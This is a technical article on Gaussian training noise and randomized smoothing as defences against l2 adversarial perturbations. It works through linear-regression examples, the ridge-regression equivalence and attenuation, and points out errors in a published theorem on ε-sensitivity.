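# Gaussian input noise and randomized smoothing against l2 adversarial attacks, and their effect on model sensitivity

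## Adversarial attacks, sensitivity and the two uses of Gaussian noise

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. Its input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the results of a patient's blood tests. Its output is a number in regression, or one label from a fixed set in classification. In many models, especially neural networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the output badly if someone chooses the change for that purpose. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard example, in which a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda causes a network to label it a gibbon.

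Adding random noise is one of the simplest defenses against adversarial attacks. Engineers add Gaussian noise (random numbers that follow the bell curve) to the inputs either while training the model or while using it. These two procedures do different things, although they look similar and the literature sometimes gives them the same name.

### The l2 attack

An l2 attack with radius r is a change δ to an input, chosen to do the most harm, whose Euclidean length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) is at most r. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the model completely, which is pessimistic for most real systems but gives the worst case. Harm means a different label in classification and a larger error in regression, where almost any change to the input moves the output a little.

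The linear regression f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ predicts 7 at x = (1, 1). If the true value is 6, the squared error is 1. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the prediction further and can change the input by a vector δ of l2 length at most 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the second input, which has the larger coefficient, raises the prediction by 0.4. Changing both inputs in proportion to their coefficients, with δ = (0.06, 0.08), raises it by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. No other change of that length raises it more, because the coefficient vector (3, 4) has length 5 and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction can move by at most 0.1 × 5. This attack increases the error from 1 to 1.5 and the squared error from 1 to 2.25.

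The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. For a linear model with coefficient vector β, the worst squared error within radius r is

(|y − β·x| + r‖β‖)²,

as Ribeiro and Schön (2022) prove in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. The attack that achieves it has length r and lies along β, with whichever sign makes the existing error worse; *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) gives it explicitly. Two things therefore decide how much an attack hurts: how wrong the model already was, and how long its coefficient vector is.

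Whether a given r counts as small depends on the data. For ordinary photographs with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 or a thousand pixels by 8 each, on the original scale. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) calls an attack small when r is far below the average length of a data point. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (Deng, Dwork and colleagues, 2020) sets the radius to a fraction ε of the average input length. That average is 9.21 for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, so ε = 0.05 gives r ≈ 0.46.

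### How long Gaussian noise is

Isotropic Gaussian noise gives each of the d coordinates an independent random draw with mean zero and the same variance σ², so no direction is more likely than another. The squared length of the noise vector is the sum of the d squared draws, each of which averages σ², so it averages dσ². Because the draws are independent, large and small squares largely offset each other when d is large, and the length settles near σ√d. The exact mean length is σ√2 · Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), where Γ is the gamma function. Deng and colleagues approximate the square of this gamma ratio as d/2, which again gives σ√d. The length's standard deviation is only about 0.7σ, however large d becomes.

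For images, this makes the noise much larger than the attack. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the square root of that is about 388. Among the noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, σ = 0.25 worked best against attacks of radius 0.5. Noise at that level has a length of about 97, nearly two hundred times that of the attack. They suggest that the method can be interpreted as using a large random change to drown out a small deliberate one.

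However, comparing lengths overstates the damage that the noise does. The noise vector's length is spread over all d directions, and its component along any direction fixed in advance is a single Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. A linear model responds only to the direction of β, so noise moves its prediction by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖β‖, which equals the shift that an attack of radius σ would cause. In the example above, noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the prediction by about 0.5. Adding a million inputs with coefficients of zero would not change this, even though the noise vector would then be about 100 units long. The useful ratio for comparing an attack with noise is therefore r/σ, since r/(σ√d) reveals very little about their relative effects.

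This is only a rough guide for a neural network, because the network is not linear and noise of this length moves an image into a region that, as Cohen and colleagues point out, contains practically no clean images.

### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Training noise is added only while the model is being fitted. For each training example, the engineer draws a noise vector and adds it to the input but leaves the correct answer unchanged, usually with fresh draws on every pass through the data. The finished model receives clean inputs and computes one output for each, but its coefficients or weights differ from those that clean data would have produced.

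According to the analysis by Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Gaussian noise in training acts as a penalty on the curvature of the fitted function, and they report average gains on clean, noisy and unfamiliar data. An attacker, however, does not sample at random. In high dimensions a random vector almost never points along the most harmful direction, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail under a much shorter attack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, recall an earlier proposal to gain adversarial robustness through robustness to Gaussian noise, which later work found ineffective. They do not claim that their own noise-based training provides adversarial robustness by itself, and training noise alone does not guarantee it.

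Prediction noise starts from a finished model, the base model, and never touches its weights. To answer a query x, the computer draws many noise vectors, runs the base model on each noisy copy of x, and combines the outputs. In regression the combination is a mean or a median, in classification a majority vote. The function that takes x to the combined output is a new model, the smoothed model. With a mean it is

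g(x) = E[f(x + e)], where e ~ N(0, σ²I),

and the computer approximates that expectation by averaging over a finite number of draws. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, call the method post-processing, which is apt. It applies to any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses, since all it needs from the base model is its outputs.

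A one-dimensional example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a base model returns 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. Near zero, a tiny change in x can flip the output between 0 and 1. Averaging the model's output over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 gives a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 0.8, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the smoothed output by at most 0.08.

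The difference between the two uses is clearest in linear regression. Averaging β·(x + e) over noise e with mean zero gives β·x, so averaging over noise at prediction time does not change the model's output. Adding noise during training does, because it shrinks the coefficients.

People who smooth a classifier nearly always add Gaussian noise both in training and at prediction. The guarantee comes from the prediction step and holds for any base model, but it may be weak if the model was trained only on clean images, because such a model may not recognise noisy ones and its predictions vary across noisy copies of the same image. Cohen and colleagues therefore train their base models with Gaussian noise of the same variance they use at prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that without this training the share of images with a correct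 and provably stable label drops sharply, both on ImageNet and on the smaller image set CIFAR-10.

In most of this literature, "randomized smoothing" refers to the prediction step, but Deng and colleagues use it for training noise. They introduce the technique of Cohen and colleagues, but their theorem concerns a linear regression fitted to noisy inputs, with no averaging at prediction, so it is not a result about smoothed models. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use the term legitimately for another procedure that is easy to confuse with training noise. They randomize whole training sets, train a model on each version, and average the models' outputs. The averaging yields a guarantee against attackers who tamper with the training data. It is safest to speak of training noise when an engineer fits one model to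 noisy inputs, and to keep "randomized smoothing" for the construction of a smoothed model at prediction.

### Four measures of robustness

"Sensitivity" is just as slippery a word, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating properties of different objects as one quantity.

A model's output sensitivity is the most its prediction can change per unit of l2 change in the input. For a linear model it equals ‖β‖, the length of the coefficient vector, which is 5 in the example above. The definition does not involve accuracy, so a model that returns zero for every input has an output sensitivity of zero even though its predictions are useless.

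Adversarial loss takes the correct answers into account. It is the expected loss when an attacker changes every input in the worst way within the attack radius r, so it depends on both the model and the data distribution. At r = 0 it equals the ordinary expected loss. As r grows, even the best possible estimator can do much worse, according to *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), which studies regression with no assumed functional form. For linear models, Ribeiro and Schön show that the adversarial loss always lies between one and two times the sum of the ordinary loss and r²‖β‖². It is therefore low only when the model is accurate and its coefficients are small. The model that always returns zero has a squared error of 36 on the example above, where the true value was 6, and no attack can change that.

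Adversarial training minimises this loss directly. For linear regression, that means choosing β to minimise the average of (|yᵢ − β·xᵢ| + r‖β‖)² over the training examples, a form that *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) takes as its starting point. Neural networks have no such formula, so training alternates between searching for a harmful change to each input, usually in small steps that raise the loss, and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Cohen and colleagues rate adversarial training as the most successful empirical defence up to 2019. However, the search may miss the worst change, so a model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one.

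The third measure, ε-sensitivity, comes from Deng and colleagues, who also call it adversarial cost. It is the increase in ordinary loss on unaltered data when the same kind of model is fitted by adversarial training with relative budget ε instead of in the ordinary way. It describes a class of models together with its fitting procedure and the data, so it does not measure how easily an attacker can change a particular prediction. For example, if the class contains only the model 3x₁ + 4x₂, both procedures return that model and the ε-sensitivity is zero, but the output sensitivity is still 5.

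A certified radius is the most local of the four, since it belongs to one input of one smoothed model. It is a distance R within which the label provably cannot change, and the same model may have a large radius at one photograph and none at another. In classification, the radius depends on σ and on how lopsided the vote is. For regression, Zhang and Frank instead require the output to stay within a chosen tolerance. Both certificates cover only stability, so a smoothed classifier can have a certified radius at an input it mislabels.

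### Where smoothing came from

The first proof of this kind came from research on privacy. A differentially private computation is random enough that changing one record in a database barely affects the probability of any result. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a network's noisy scores meet the privacy condition, a small attack can change their averages only slightly, so a label that leads by a wide enough margin still has the highest average. The paper's system, PixelDP, adds noise at the input or after a later layer and estimates the average scores from repeated draws. It was the first certified defence to work on networks large enough for ImageNet. Earlier methods had averaged over noise only as a heuristic.

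Later in 2018 Li and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one from information theory. They bounded the Rényi divergence between the noisy outputs for an original input and for an attacked one. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and bounding it gave a larger radius for the same votes. Both results still always understated the smoothed model's robustness. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a tight bound, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Their argument did not involve differential privacy, so they dropped the name PixelDP and called the operation randomized smoothing. They used it to certify a correct label for 49 per cent of the ImageNet test images they tried, against every attack of l2 length below 0.5.

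## How noise on the training inputs shrinks a linear regression

In linear regression, training noise has an exact effect that takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that the data follow

y = β·x + ξ,

where x is a vector of d inputs, β is the true coefficient vector and ξ is label noise, the part of y that the inputs cannot explain. Every input has mean zero and variance σ_x², and no two inputs are correlated, so their covariance matrix is σ_x²I. The label noise has mean zero and variance σ_ξ² and is independent of x. An engineer adds training noise e ~ N(0, σ_r²I) to x, leaves y alone, and looks for the coefficient vector θ with the smallest expected squared error on the noisy inputs. Assume for now that the engineer has unlimited data, so that sampling error plays no part.

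The error on a noisy example is y − θ·(x + e), which equals (β − θ)·x + ξ − θ·e. These three terms are uncorrelated and have mean zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

σ_x²‖β − θ‖² + σ_ξ² + σ_r²‖θ‖².

The part with σ_x² is smallest when θ = β, and the part with σ_r² is smallest when θ = 0. The best θ is a compromise between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ_x²(θ − β) + σ_r²θ = 0, and therefore

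θ = kβ, with k = σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_r²) = 1/(1 + t),

where t = σ_r²/σ_x² is the noise ratio. Every coefficient shrinks by the same factor k, and the vector keeps its direction.

Deng and colleagues derive this solution from covariances. When the inputs are uncorrelated, least squares divides each input's covariance with the label by that input's variance. Training noise raises the variance from σ_x² to σ_x² + σ_r² but doesn't change the covariance, because the noise is unrelated to y. The derivation also holds when the true relationship is curved. In that case, β is the best linear approximation on clean inputs, and the noise shrinks it by k.

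The factor k also has an intuitive explanation. If the inputs are Gaussian, the best guess at a clean input is k times its noisy version, since an unusually large value is probably due in part to the noise. The fitted model in effect applies β to this guess. At prediction the inputs are clean, but the model still scales them by k, which makes it less sensitive than the true relationship and also less accurate.

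### A running example

Let σ_x² = 1, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ_ξ² = 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio S = σ_x²‖β‖²/σ_ξ² is then 10, so the inputs account for ten times as much of the variance in y as the label noise does. Without noise on the training inputs, the fit recovers β, so the output sensitivity is 1 and an attack of radius 0.5 moves the prediction by 0.5.

Training noise with t = 0.25 has a standard deviation half that of each input. The shrinkage factor is then k = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the same attack moves the prediction by 0.4 instead of 0.5. The calculation does not depend on the number of inputs.

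On clean inputs, the shrunken model has an expected squared error of σ_ξ² + (1 − k)²σ_x²‖β‖² = 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14, compared with 0.1 for the true coefficients. On noisy inputs, the shrunken model does better, with an error of 0.30 compared with 0.35. Least squares fits the noisy training inputs, whose distribution differs from that of the inputs the model will be used on. Whether the shrinkage is worth the added error on clean inputs depends on the attack radius and S, which together determine the best noise level.

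### The equivalence with ridge regression

Real datasets are finite. Take n examples and, for each one, average the squared error over every possible noise draw. The cross term between the noise and the existing error averages to zero, which leaves (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + σ_r²‖θ‖². Summing over the dataset gives

Σ(yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + nσ_r²‖θ‖².

This is the objective of ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the ordinary sum of squares, with λ = nσ_r². Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, traces the method to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970 and gives its solution,

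θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the matrix with one training example in each row. Adding λ to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by λ. The inverse therefore exists even when there are more inputs than examples, a case in which ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions.

According to *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013), the correspondence is exact in linear regression because the squared loss is quadratic; for most other models, a simple penalty of this kind is only an approximation. The derivation uses only the noise's mean and covariance, so for a linear model the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, but its variance does have to be constant. In *Whiteout* (2016), Li and Liu make the noise variance depend on the weight it passes through. If the variance for a weight w is σ²/|w|, the noise contributes w² · σ²/|w| = σ²|w| to the squared error. This is the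 penalty used in the lasso, a relative of ridge regression that sets some coefficients exactly to zero.

Hastie describes another way to get the ridge solution from ordinary least-squares software, which is to add one artificial example, labeled zero, on each coordinate axis at distance √λ from the origin. A large coefficient on an input would produce a large error at the artificial point on that axis, so the fit shrinks the coefficient. The artificial points spread the data around the origin, much as noise spreads it around every real example.

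Most regressions also include an intercept, a constant that the model adds to every prediction. The noise is added only to the inputs, so the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, and heavy training noise pushes predictions towards the average label rather than zero.

Because λ = nσ_r² grows with n, training noise of fixed variance shrinks the coefficients by about the same factor however much data an analyst collects. The diagonal entries of XᵀX grow roughly as nσ_x², and the penalty grows as nσ_r², so the shrinkage factor settles at nσ_x²/(nσ_x² + nσ_r²), the same k as before. If the analyst instead fixes λ, the penalty matters less as n grows, and the ridge coefficients approach the least-squares ones.

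With few examples, shrinkage can even help on clean data, because least squares fits some of the label noise and its coefficients vary widely from one sample to another. Hastie simulates a linear model with 100 examples and 54 inputs, and finds that the least-squares coefficients are right on average but often far off individually. Ridge coefficients with a suitable penalty are much closer to the truth and predict better. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always gives a smaller expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares, a result that Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague (2026) review in *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error*. The rise from 0.1 to 0.14 in the running example therefore applies when data are unlimited. On a small dataset, a little training noise may not increase the error on clean data.

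### One noisy copy of the data

*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) describes the equivalence as holding in expectation. An engineer who adds noise to the dataset once and fits a regression to the result does not get the ridge solution, because the fit depends on which noise vectors were drawn.

A dataset with two examples and one input shows how much this can matter. Let the inputs be 1 and −1 with labels 1 and −1, so that the clean slope is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the noise be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, which has variance 0.25. The ridge penalty is nσ_r² = 0.5, and the ridge slope is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. A single noisy copy gives one of the following:

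| Noise on the two inputs | Noisy inputs | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0.67 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0.8 |
| −0.5, +0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 2 |

In the last row, the noise moves both inputs towards zero and doubles the fitted slope relative to the clean fit, so noise meant to make the model less sensitive makes it more sensitive. Fitting one line to all four copies together gives a slope of 8/10 = 0.8, which is exactly the ridge slope.

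Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, so training on a finite number of noisy copies only approximates the average over the noise. Hastie makes m copies of each example, keeps the original label, and adds noise of variance λ/n to the inputs. The fit approaches ridge regression as m grows. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) proves a similar limit for a larger class of models, in which the penalty weights some coefficients more than others. Drawing fresh noise on every pass through the data also approximates the average.

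A large dataset also helps, because the noise averages out across examples as well as copies. For a single noisy copy, Deng and colleagues give the distance between the fitted coefficients and their population value as on the order of √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of examples. This distance is small when examples far outnumber inputs. When inputs outnumber examples, a single copy doesn't protect the model the way ridge regression does, because infinitely many coefficient vectors still fit the noisy data perfectly.

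### Attenuation in errors-in-variables models

Charles Spearman described this shrinkage in 1904, and statisticians usually call it attenuation, or regression dilution. It arises in errors-in-variables models, where the analyst wants to estimate the effect of a quantity but has only an imperfect measurement of it. For example, a patient's long-term average blood pressure may affect some outcome, but the clinic records a single reading that also reflects the time of day and how nervous the patient was.

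*Reflection on modern methods*, an article on epidemiological studies, gives the fitted slope for one such measurement as ρ times the true slope. ρ is the same ratio as k: the variance of the true quantity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement error. If ρ is 0.8 and a one-unit increase in true blood pressure raises the outcome by 1, the fitted slope is 0.8.

For an epidemiologist this is a problem, because the study was meant to find the effect of blood pressure and has understated it by a fifth. Dividing the fitted slope by ρ corrects the estimate. With several inputs, *Debiased inference in error-in-variable problems with non-Gaussian measurement error* (2025) restores the term that the noise removed. For least squares, this amounts to subtracting n times the noise covariance from the Gram matrix of the noisy inputs, whereas ridge regression adds a term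 to the Gram matrix of the clean inputs. The correction requires an estimate of the error variance, often from repeated measurements of the same people. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague report that most researchers make no correction even when they know about the error, partly because they lack this estimate.

An engineer who adds training noise knows its variance exactly and could undo the shrinkage, most simply by removing the noise. The reason to keep it is that a shorter coefficient vector limits the harm an attack can do, whether or not the coefficients are accurate. A slope of 0.8 misstates the effect of blood pressure, but it can still be a good choice for a model whose inputs someone may tamper with.

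Adversarial training shrinks coefficients too. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared it with ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. The coefficients changed in very similar ways as they raised the attack radius in one method and the penalty in the other. Beyond a certain radius, however, adversarial training sets every coefficient to exactly zero, whereas ridge regression, and therefore training noise, only brings them close to zero. The similarity supports training noise as a rough substitute for adversarial training in linear models.

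### Unequal and correlated inputs

So far every input has had the same variance and no correlation with the others. Real inputs seldom oblige. If their covariance matrix is Σ, the noisy inputs have covariance Σ + σ_r²I, while their covariance with the label is still Σβ. The population solution becomes

θ = (Σ + σ_r²I)⁻¹Σβ.

Along each principal direction of the data (an eigenvector of Σ), training noise multiplies the coefficient by v/(v + σ_r²), where v is the variance of the data in that direction. The coefficient barely changes in directions where the data vary widely and shrinks almost to zero where they hardly vary. Hastie derives the same pattern for ridge regression on a finite dataset.

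Suppose a regression without input noise gives the model 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Adding training noise of variance 0.25 to each input multiplies the coefficient of x₁ by 1/1.25 = 0.8 and that of x₂ by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the fitted model becomes 2.4x₁ + 2x₂. Its output sensitivity falls from 5 to about 3.1, and x₂ no longer has the larger coefficient.

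Training noise shrinks large coefficients on low-variance directions the most, which is a sensible way to trade accuracy for robustness. The original coefficient of 4 on x₂ explains 4² × 0.25 = 4 units of variance in the label, while the coefficient of 3 on x₁ explains 9. How far an attacker can move the prediction depends on how strongly the model responds to an input, not on how much that input normally varies. A large coefficient on a low-variance direction therefore lets an attacker change the prediction a lot while adding little predictive value.

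When inputs are correlated, noise does not necessarily shrink every coefficient. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and only x₁ affects the label, so β = (1, 0). The data have variance 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1). Training noise of variance 0.2 on each input multiplies the components of β along these directions by 0.9 and 0.5, giving fitted coefficients of (0.7, 0.2). The coefficient of x₂ rises from 0 to 0.2 because the noisy x₂ carries information about x₁ that the noisy x₁ has lost.

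In epidemiology, *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a misperception the belief that measurement error only weakens apparent effects and never creates them. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* warns that with several mismeasured inputs the bias can go in any direction. Robustness depends less on the individual coefficients than on the length of the whole coefficient vector, which falls from 1 to 0.73 in this example. Equal noise on every input shortens the vector for any Σ, because each factor v/(v + σ_r²) is below 1.

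That guarantee no longer holds if only some of the inputs get noise. Suppose the same two correlated inputs both affect the label, with β = (1, 1), and noise of variance 0.36 is added to x₁ alone. The coefficient of x₁ drops to 0.5. With uncorrelated inputs it would drop only to 0.74, in line with the finding in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) that correlation with other inputs deepens attenuation. The coefficient of x₂ rises to 1.4 because the model relies more on the clean input, and the length of the coefficient vector grows from 1.41 to 1.49. An engineer who added noise only to the inputs that seemed easiest to tamper with could therefore end up with a model more sensitive to an l2 attack than one fitted to clean data.

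## How training noise changes the cost of adversarial training

Training noise and adversarial training both shrink the coefficients of a linear regression, so an engineer could use either or both. Deng and colleagues asked whether adversarial training reduces accuracy more or less when the training inputs already contain noise. They measured this effect by ε-sensitivity, the rise in ordinary loss that adversarial training causes, and concluded that noise lowers ε-sensitivity.

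Their formula supports that conclusion only for heavy noise. If the inputs predict the label well, light noise raises the cost. In the running example, the cost returns to its starting level only after the noise has removed most of the model's accuracy.

### ε-sensitivity and the adversarial influence function

Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the expected loss on unaltered data. Let θ_ε be the parameters that minimise the adversarial loss when the attacker may move each input by up to r = ε·E‖x‖, a fraction ε of the average input length. The ε-sensitivity is

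C(ε) = E[loss at θ_ε] − E[loss at θ₀],

with both expectations taken over unaltered inputs. The attack matters only because it changes which parameters the training procedure picks. In the vocabulary of *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, C(ε) is a difference in standard risk, and the adversarial risk of the two models plays no part in it. It cannot be negative, since no parameters have a lower ordinary loss than θ₀.

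Deng and colleagues take a small C(ε) as a sign that a type of model can become robust without losing much accuracy, and they suggest using it to choose between architectures. The obstacle is θ_ε, which is expensive to find. Even a linear regression with squared loss has no closed-form solution under attack, and for quadratic models the problem is NP-hard for some sets of allowed changes. They therefore approximate θ_ε for small ε with a derivative, which they call the adversarial influence function:

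I = dθ_ε/dε at ε = 0.

The name comes from robust statistics, where an influence function gives the rate at which an estimate moves when a tiny share of contaminated data enters the sample. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) relate this idea to robust training in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*. An attack moves a data point a short distance, which slightly changes that point's influence on the fitted parameters. For small attacks, averaging these changes over the data gives the shift in the parameters that robust training produces. Their attacker differs slightly from the one in Deng and colleagues' work because its limit applies to the average change over the whole dataset, so it can move some points further than others.

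The derivative leads directly to an approximation of the cost. Expand the ordinary loss around θ₀. Its gradient there is zero, because θ₀ is a minimum, so the first term that matters is quadratic:

C(ε) ≈ ½(θ_ε − θ₀)ᵀH(θ_ε − θ₀) ≈ ½ε²·IᵀHI,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the parameters. Doubling a small ε therefore quadruples the cost. According to *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026), Fiechtner and Blanchet found the same pattern in a related problem, where the first-order term also vanishes at the parameters that minimise ordinary risk.

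For the derivative itself, Deng and colleagues prove that

I = −H⁻¹Φ.

Φ is the average change, per unit of ε, in the loss gradient with respect to the parameters when each training input undergoes its worst small change. The parameters move further when Φ is large and less when the loss is sharply curved. The formula needs only the model fitted by ordinary training, so an engineer can estimate C(ε) without adversarial training.

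Their proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, though they note that a unique, well-separated minimum with a positive definite Hessian is enough. It also assumes that the loss at every training example has a nonzero gradient with respect to the input. A model that fits some example perfectly breaks this assumption, because a squared error of zero has a gradient of zero. The formula therefore does not cover a linear regression with more features than examples, which can fit all its data exactly.

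C(ε) also measures how much adversarial training lowers the adversarial loss, as a short calculation that is not in their paper shows. For a small radius r, we can write the adversarial loss as L(θ) + rG(θ), where L is the ordinary loss and G is the extra loss per unit of attack. Moving the parameters away from θ₀ reduces rG and increases L. At the best compromise, rG falls by exactly twice as much as L rises, so the adversarial loss falls by as much as the ordinary loss rises. This fits a remark by Bartl and colleagues that re-optimising the parameters brings no first-order gain over keeping the ordinary ones.

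To leading order, C(ε) measures both the cost and the benefit of adversarial training. A low value may mean that robustness has a low cost, or that adversarial training hardly changes the model, as happens when there is little left to protect.

### The cost in a linear regression

For a linear model the calculation takes only a few lines. Let β be the best coefficient vector on clean inputs and η = y − β·x its residual. The adversarial loss of a coefficient vector θ, multiplied out, is

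E(y − θ·x)² + 2r‖θ‖·E|y − θ·x| + r²‖θ‖².

The last term is of order r², so it does not affect the derivative at zero. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance σ_x², and that E[x·sgn(η)] = 0, which means that the sign of the residual is unrelated to the inputs. The second condition holds whenever the residual is independent of inputs with mean zero. Setting the gradient to zero, to first order in r, gives 2σ_x²(θ − β) + 2r·E|η|·β/‖β‖ = 0, and so

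θ_ε ≈ β − r·(E|η|/σ_x²)·β/‖β‖.

Adversarial training moves the coefficient vector straight towards zero by a distance of r·E|η|/σ_x². The ordinary squared error rises by σ_x² times the square of that distance. Substituting r = ε·E‖x‖ gives the result that Deng and colleagues state as their Theorem 5.2:

C(ε) ≈ ε²(E‖x‖)²(E|η|)²/σ_x².

The length of β does not appear in the expression for ε-sensitivity, so two regressions with coefficient vectors of length 1 and 100 have the same ε-sensitivity if their inputs and residuals are alike, even though an attacker can move the second model's predictions a hundred times as far. Residuals matter because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error. An attack therefore increases the loss more where the model is already wrong, so adversarial training should change a model more if it is often wrong.

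In the running example (σ_x² = 1, ‖β‖ = 1, σ_ξ² = 0.1) with 100 Gaussian inputs, the average input length is about 10, so ε = 0.01 gives r ≈ 0.1. With Gaussian label noise, E|η| is √(2/π)·√0.1 ≈ 0.25. Under the small-r approximation, the coefficients shrink by about 2.5 per cent and the squared error rises by about 0.0006, from 0.1 to 0.1006. Minimising the adversarial loss exactly gives a rise of 0.0008, so the approximation is already rough at this radius, but it improves as r shrinks.

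Deng and colleagues reverse a sign in the appendix when they derive Theorem 5.2 for linear models. If y is above the prediction, the worst attack lowers the prediction further by moving x along −β, but they move it along +β. Carried through the derivation, this error would make adversarial training lengthen the coefficient vector. It does not affect the cost, which depends on the square of the shift, and their general formula and treatment of quadratic models have the right sign.

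The theorem's formula for the cost is also missing a factor of ½. It is correct for the squared error, but the appendix uses half the squared error as its loss, which halves the cost. The factor cancels when one compares the cost with and without noise.

Bartl and colleagues independently confirm the direction of the shift. Training against their attacker, whose budget δ applies to the average squared change, shrinks the coefficients towards zero by δ√V/σ_x², where V is the mean squared residual. The root mean square residual √V replaces E|η| because this attacker concentrates the budget on the examples with large errors. With Gaussian residuals, the resulting cost is π/2 ≈ 1.6 times as high as for an attacker with the same budget at every example. They also derive the corresponding shift for a relative of the lasso and report that it fits exact solutions remarkably well on 2,000 simulated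 observations of ten inputs.

The formula also says something about the number of inputs. Deng and colleagues suppose that M inputs affect the label, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the model uses only m of them. With inputs of variance 1, the ε-sensitivity is then about

(2/π)·ε²·m(M − m + σ_ξ²).

With M = 20 and σ_ξ² = 2, the factor m(M − m + σ_ξ²) is 21 for a model that uses one input, 121 for eleven inputs and 40 for all twenty. The cost of adversarial training rises and then falls as the model uses more inputs.

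This pattern comes mostly from how the attack is defined. The radius is a fraction of the average input length, which grows roughly as √m, so the radius grows with every input the model uses. At a fixed radius, each extra input would reduce the residual and therefore the cost. Deng and colleagues find no simple rule for more flexible models either. A quadratic model has a lower ε-sensitivity than a linear one when the true relationship is strongly curved, but can have a higher one when the relationship is nearly straight.

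### Theorem 5.4 and a factor of two

Deng and colleagues then add training noise, which they call randomized smoothing although they average nothing at prediction. Their Theorem 5.4 compares the ε-sensitivity of a linear regression fitted to inputs with noise of variance σ_r² with that of one fitted to clean inputs. The theorem gives the ratio of the two as

[σ_x²/(σ_x² + σ_r²)]·[1 + c·σ_r²σ_x²‖β‖²/((σ_x² + σ_r²)σ_ξ²)], with c = 2,

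plus a sampling error that vanishes when examples far outnumber inputs. In terms of the noise ratio t = σ_r²/σ_x² and the signal-to-noise ratio S, this is

(1 + t + cSt)/(1 + t)².

The value of c is wrong. It should be 1, as a direct derivation shows.

Theorem 5.2 applies to noisy inputs once two quantities change. The input variance becomes σ_x² + σ_r², and the residual becomes that of the best linear fit to noisy inputs, whose coefficient vector is kβ with k = 1/(1 + t). As in the derivation of k, this residual has three uncorrelated parts: one from x with variance (1 − k)²σ_x²‖β‖², the label noise with variance σ_ξ², and one from the training noise e with variance k²σ_r²‖β‖². The parts that involve β together contribute

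σ_x²‖β‖²·(t² + t)/(1 + t)² = σ_x²‖β‖²·t/(1 + t).

The residual variance is therefore σ_ξ²·(1 + St/(1 + t)), compared with σ_ξ² without noise. Dividing the ratio of these two variances by the ratio of input variances, 1 + t, gives (1 + t + St)/(1 + t)², which is the formula above with c = 1.

The proof at the end of the appendix uses the same argument and splits the residual correctly. But Deng and colleagues write σ_r²σ_x²‖β‖²/(σ_x² + σ_r²) for the variance of the part with x and again for the part with e. That expression is already the sum of the two variances, so they count it twice. In the running example at t = 0.25, the part with x has variance 0.04 and the part with e has variance 0.16, for a total of 0.20. The appendix gives 0.20 for each, so the residual variance comes out as 0.50 instead of 0.30.

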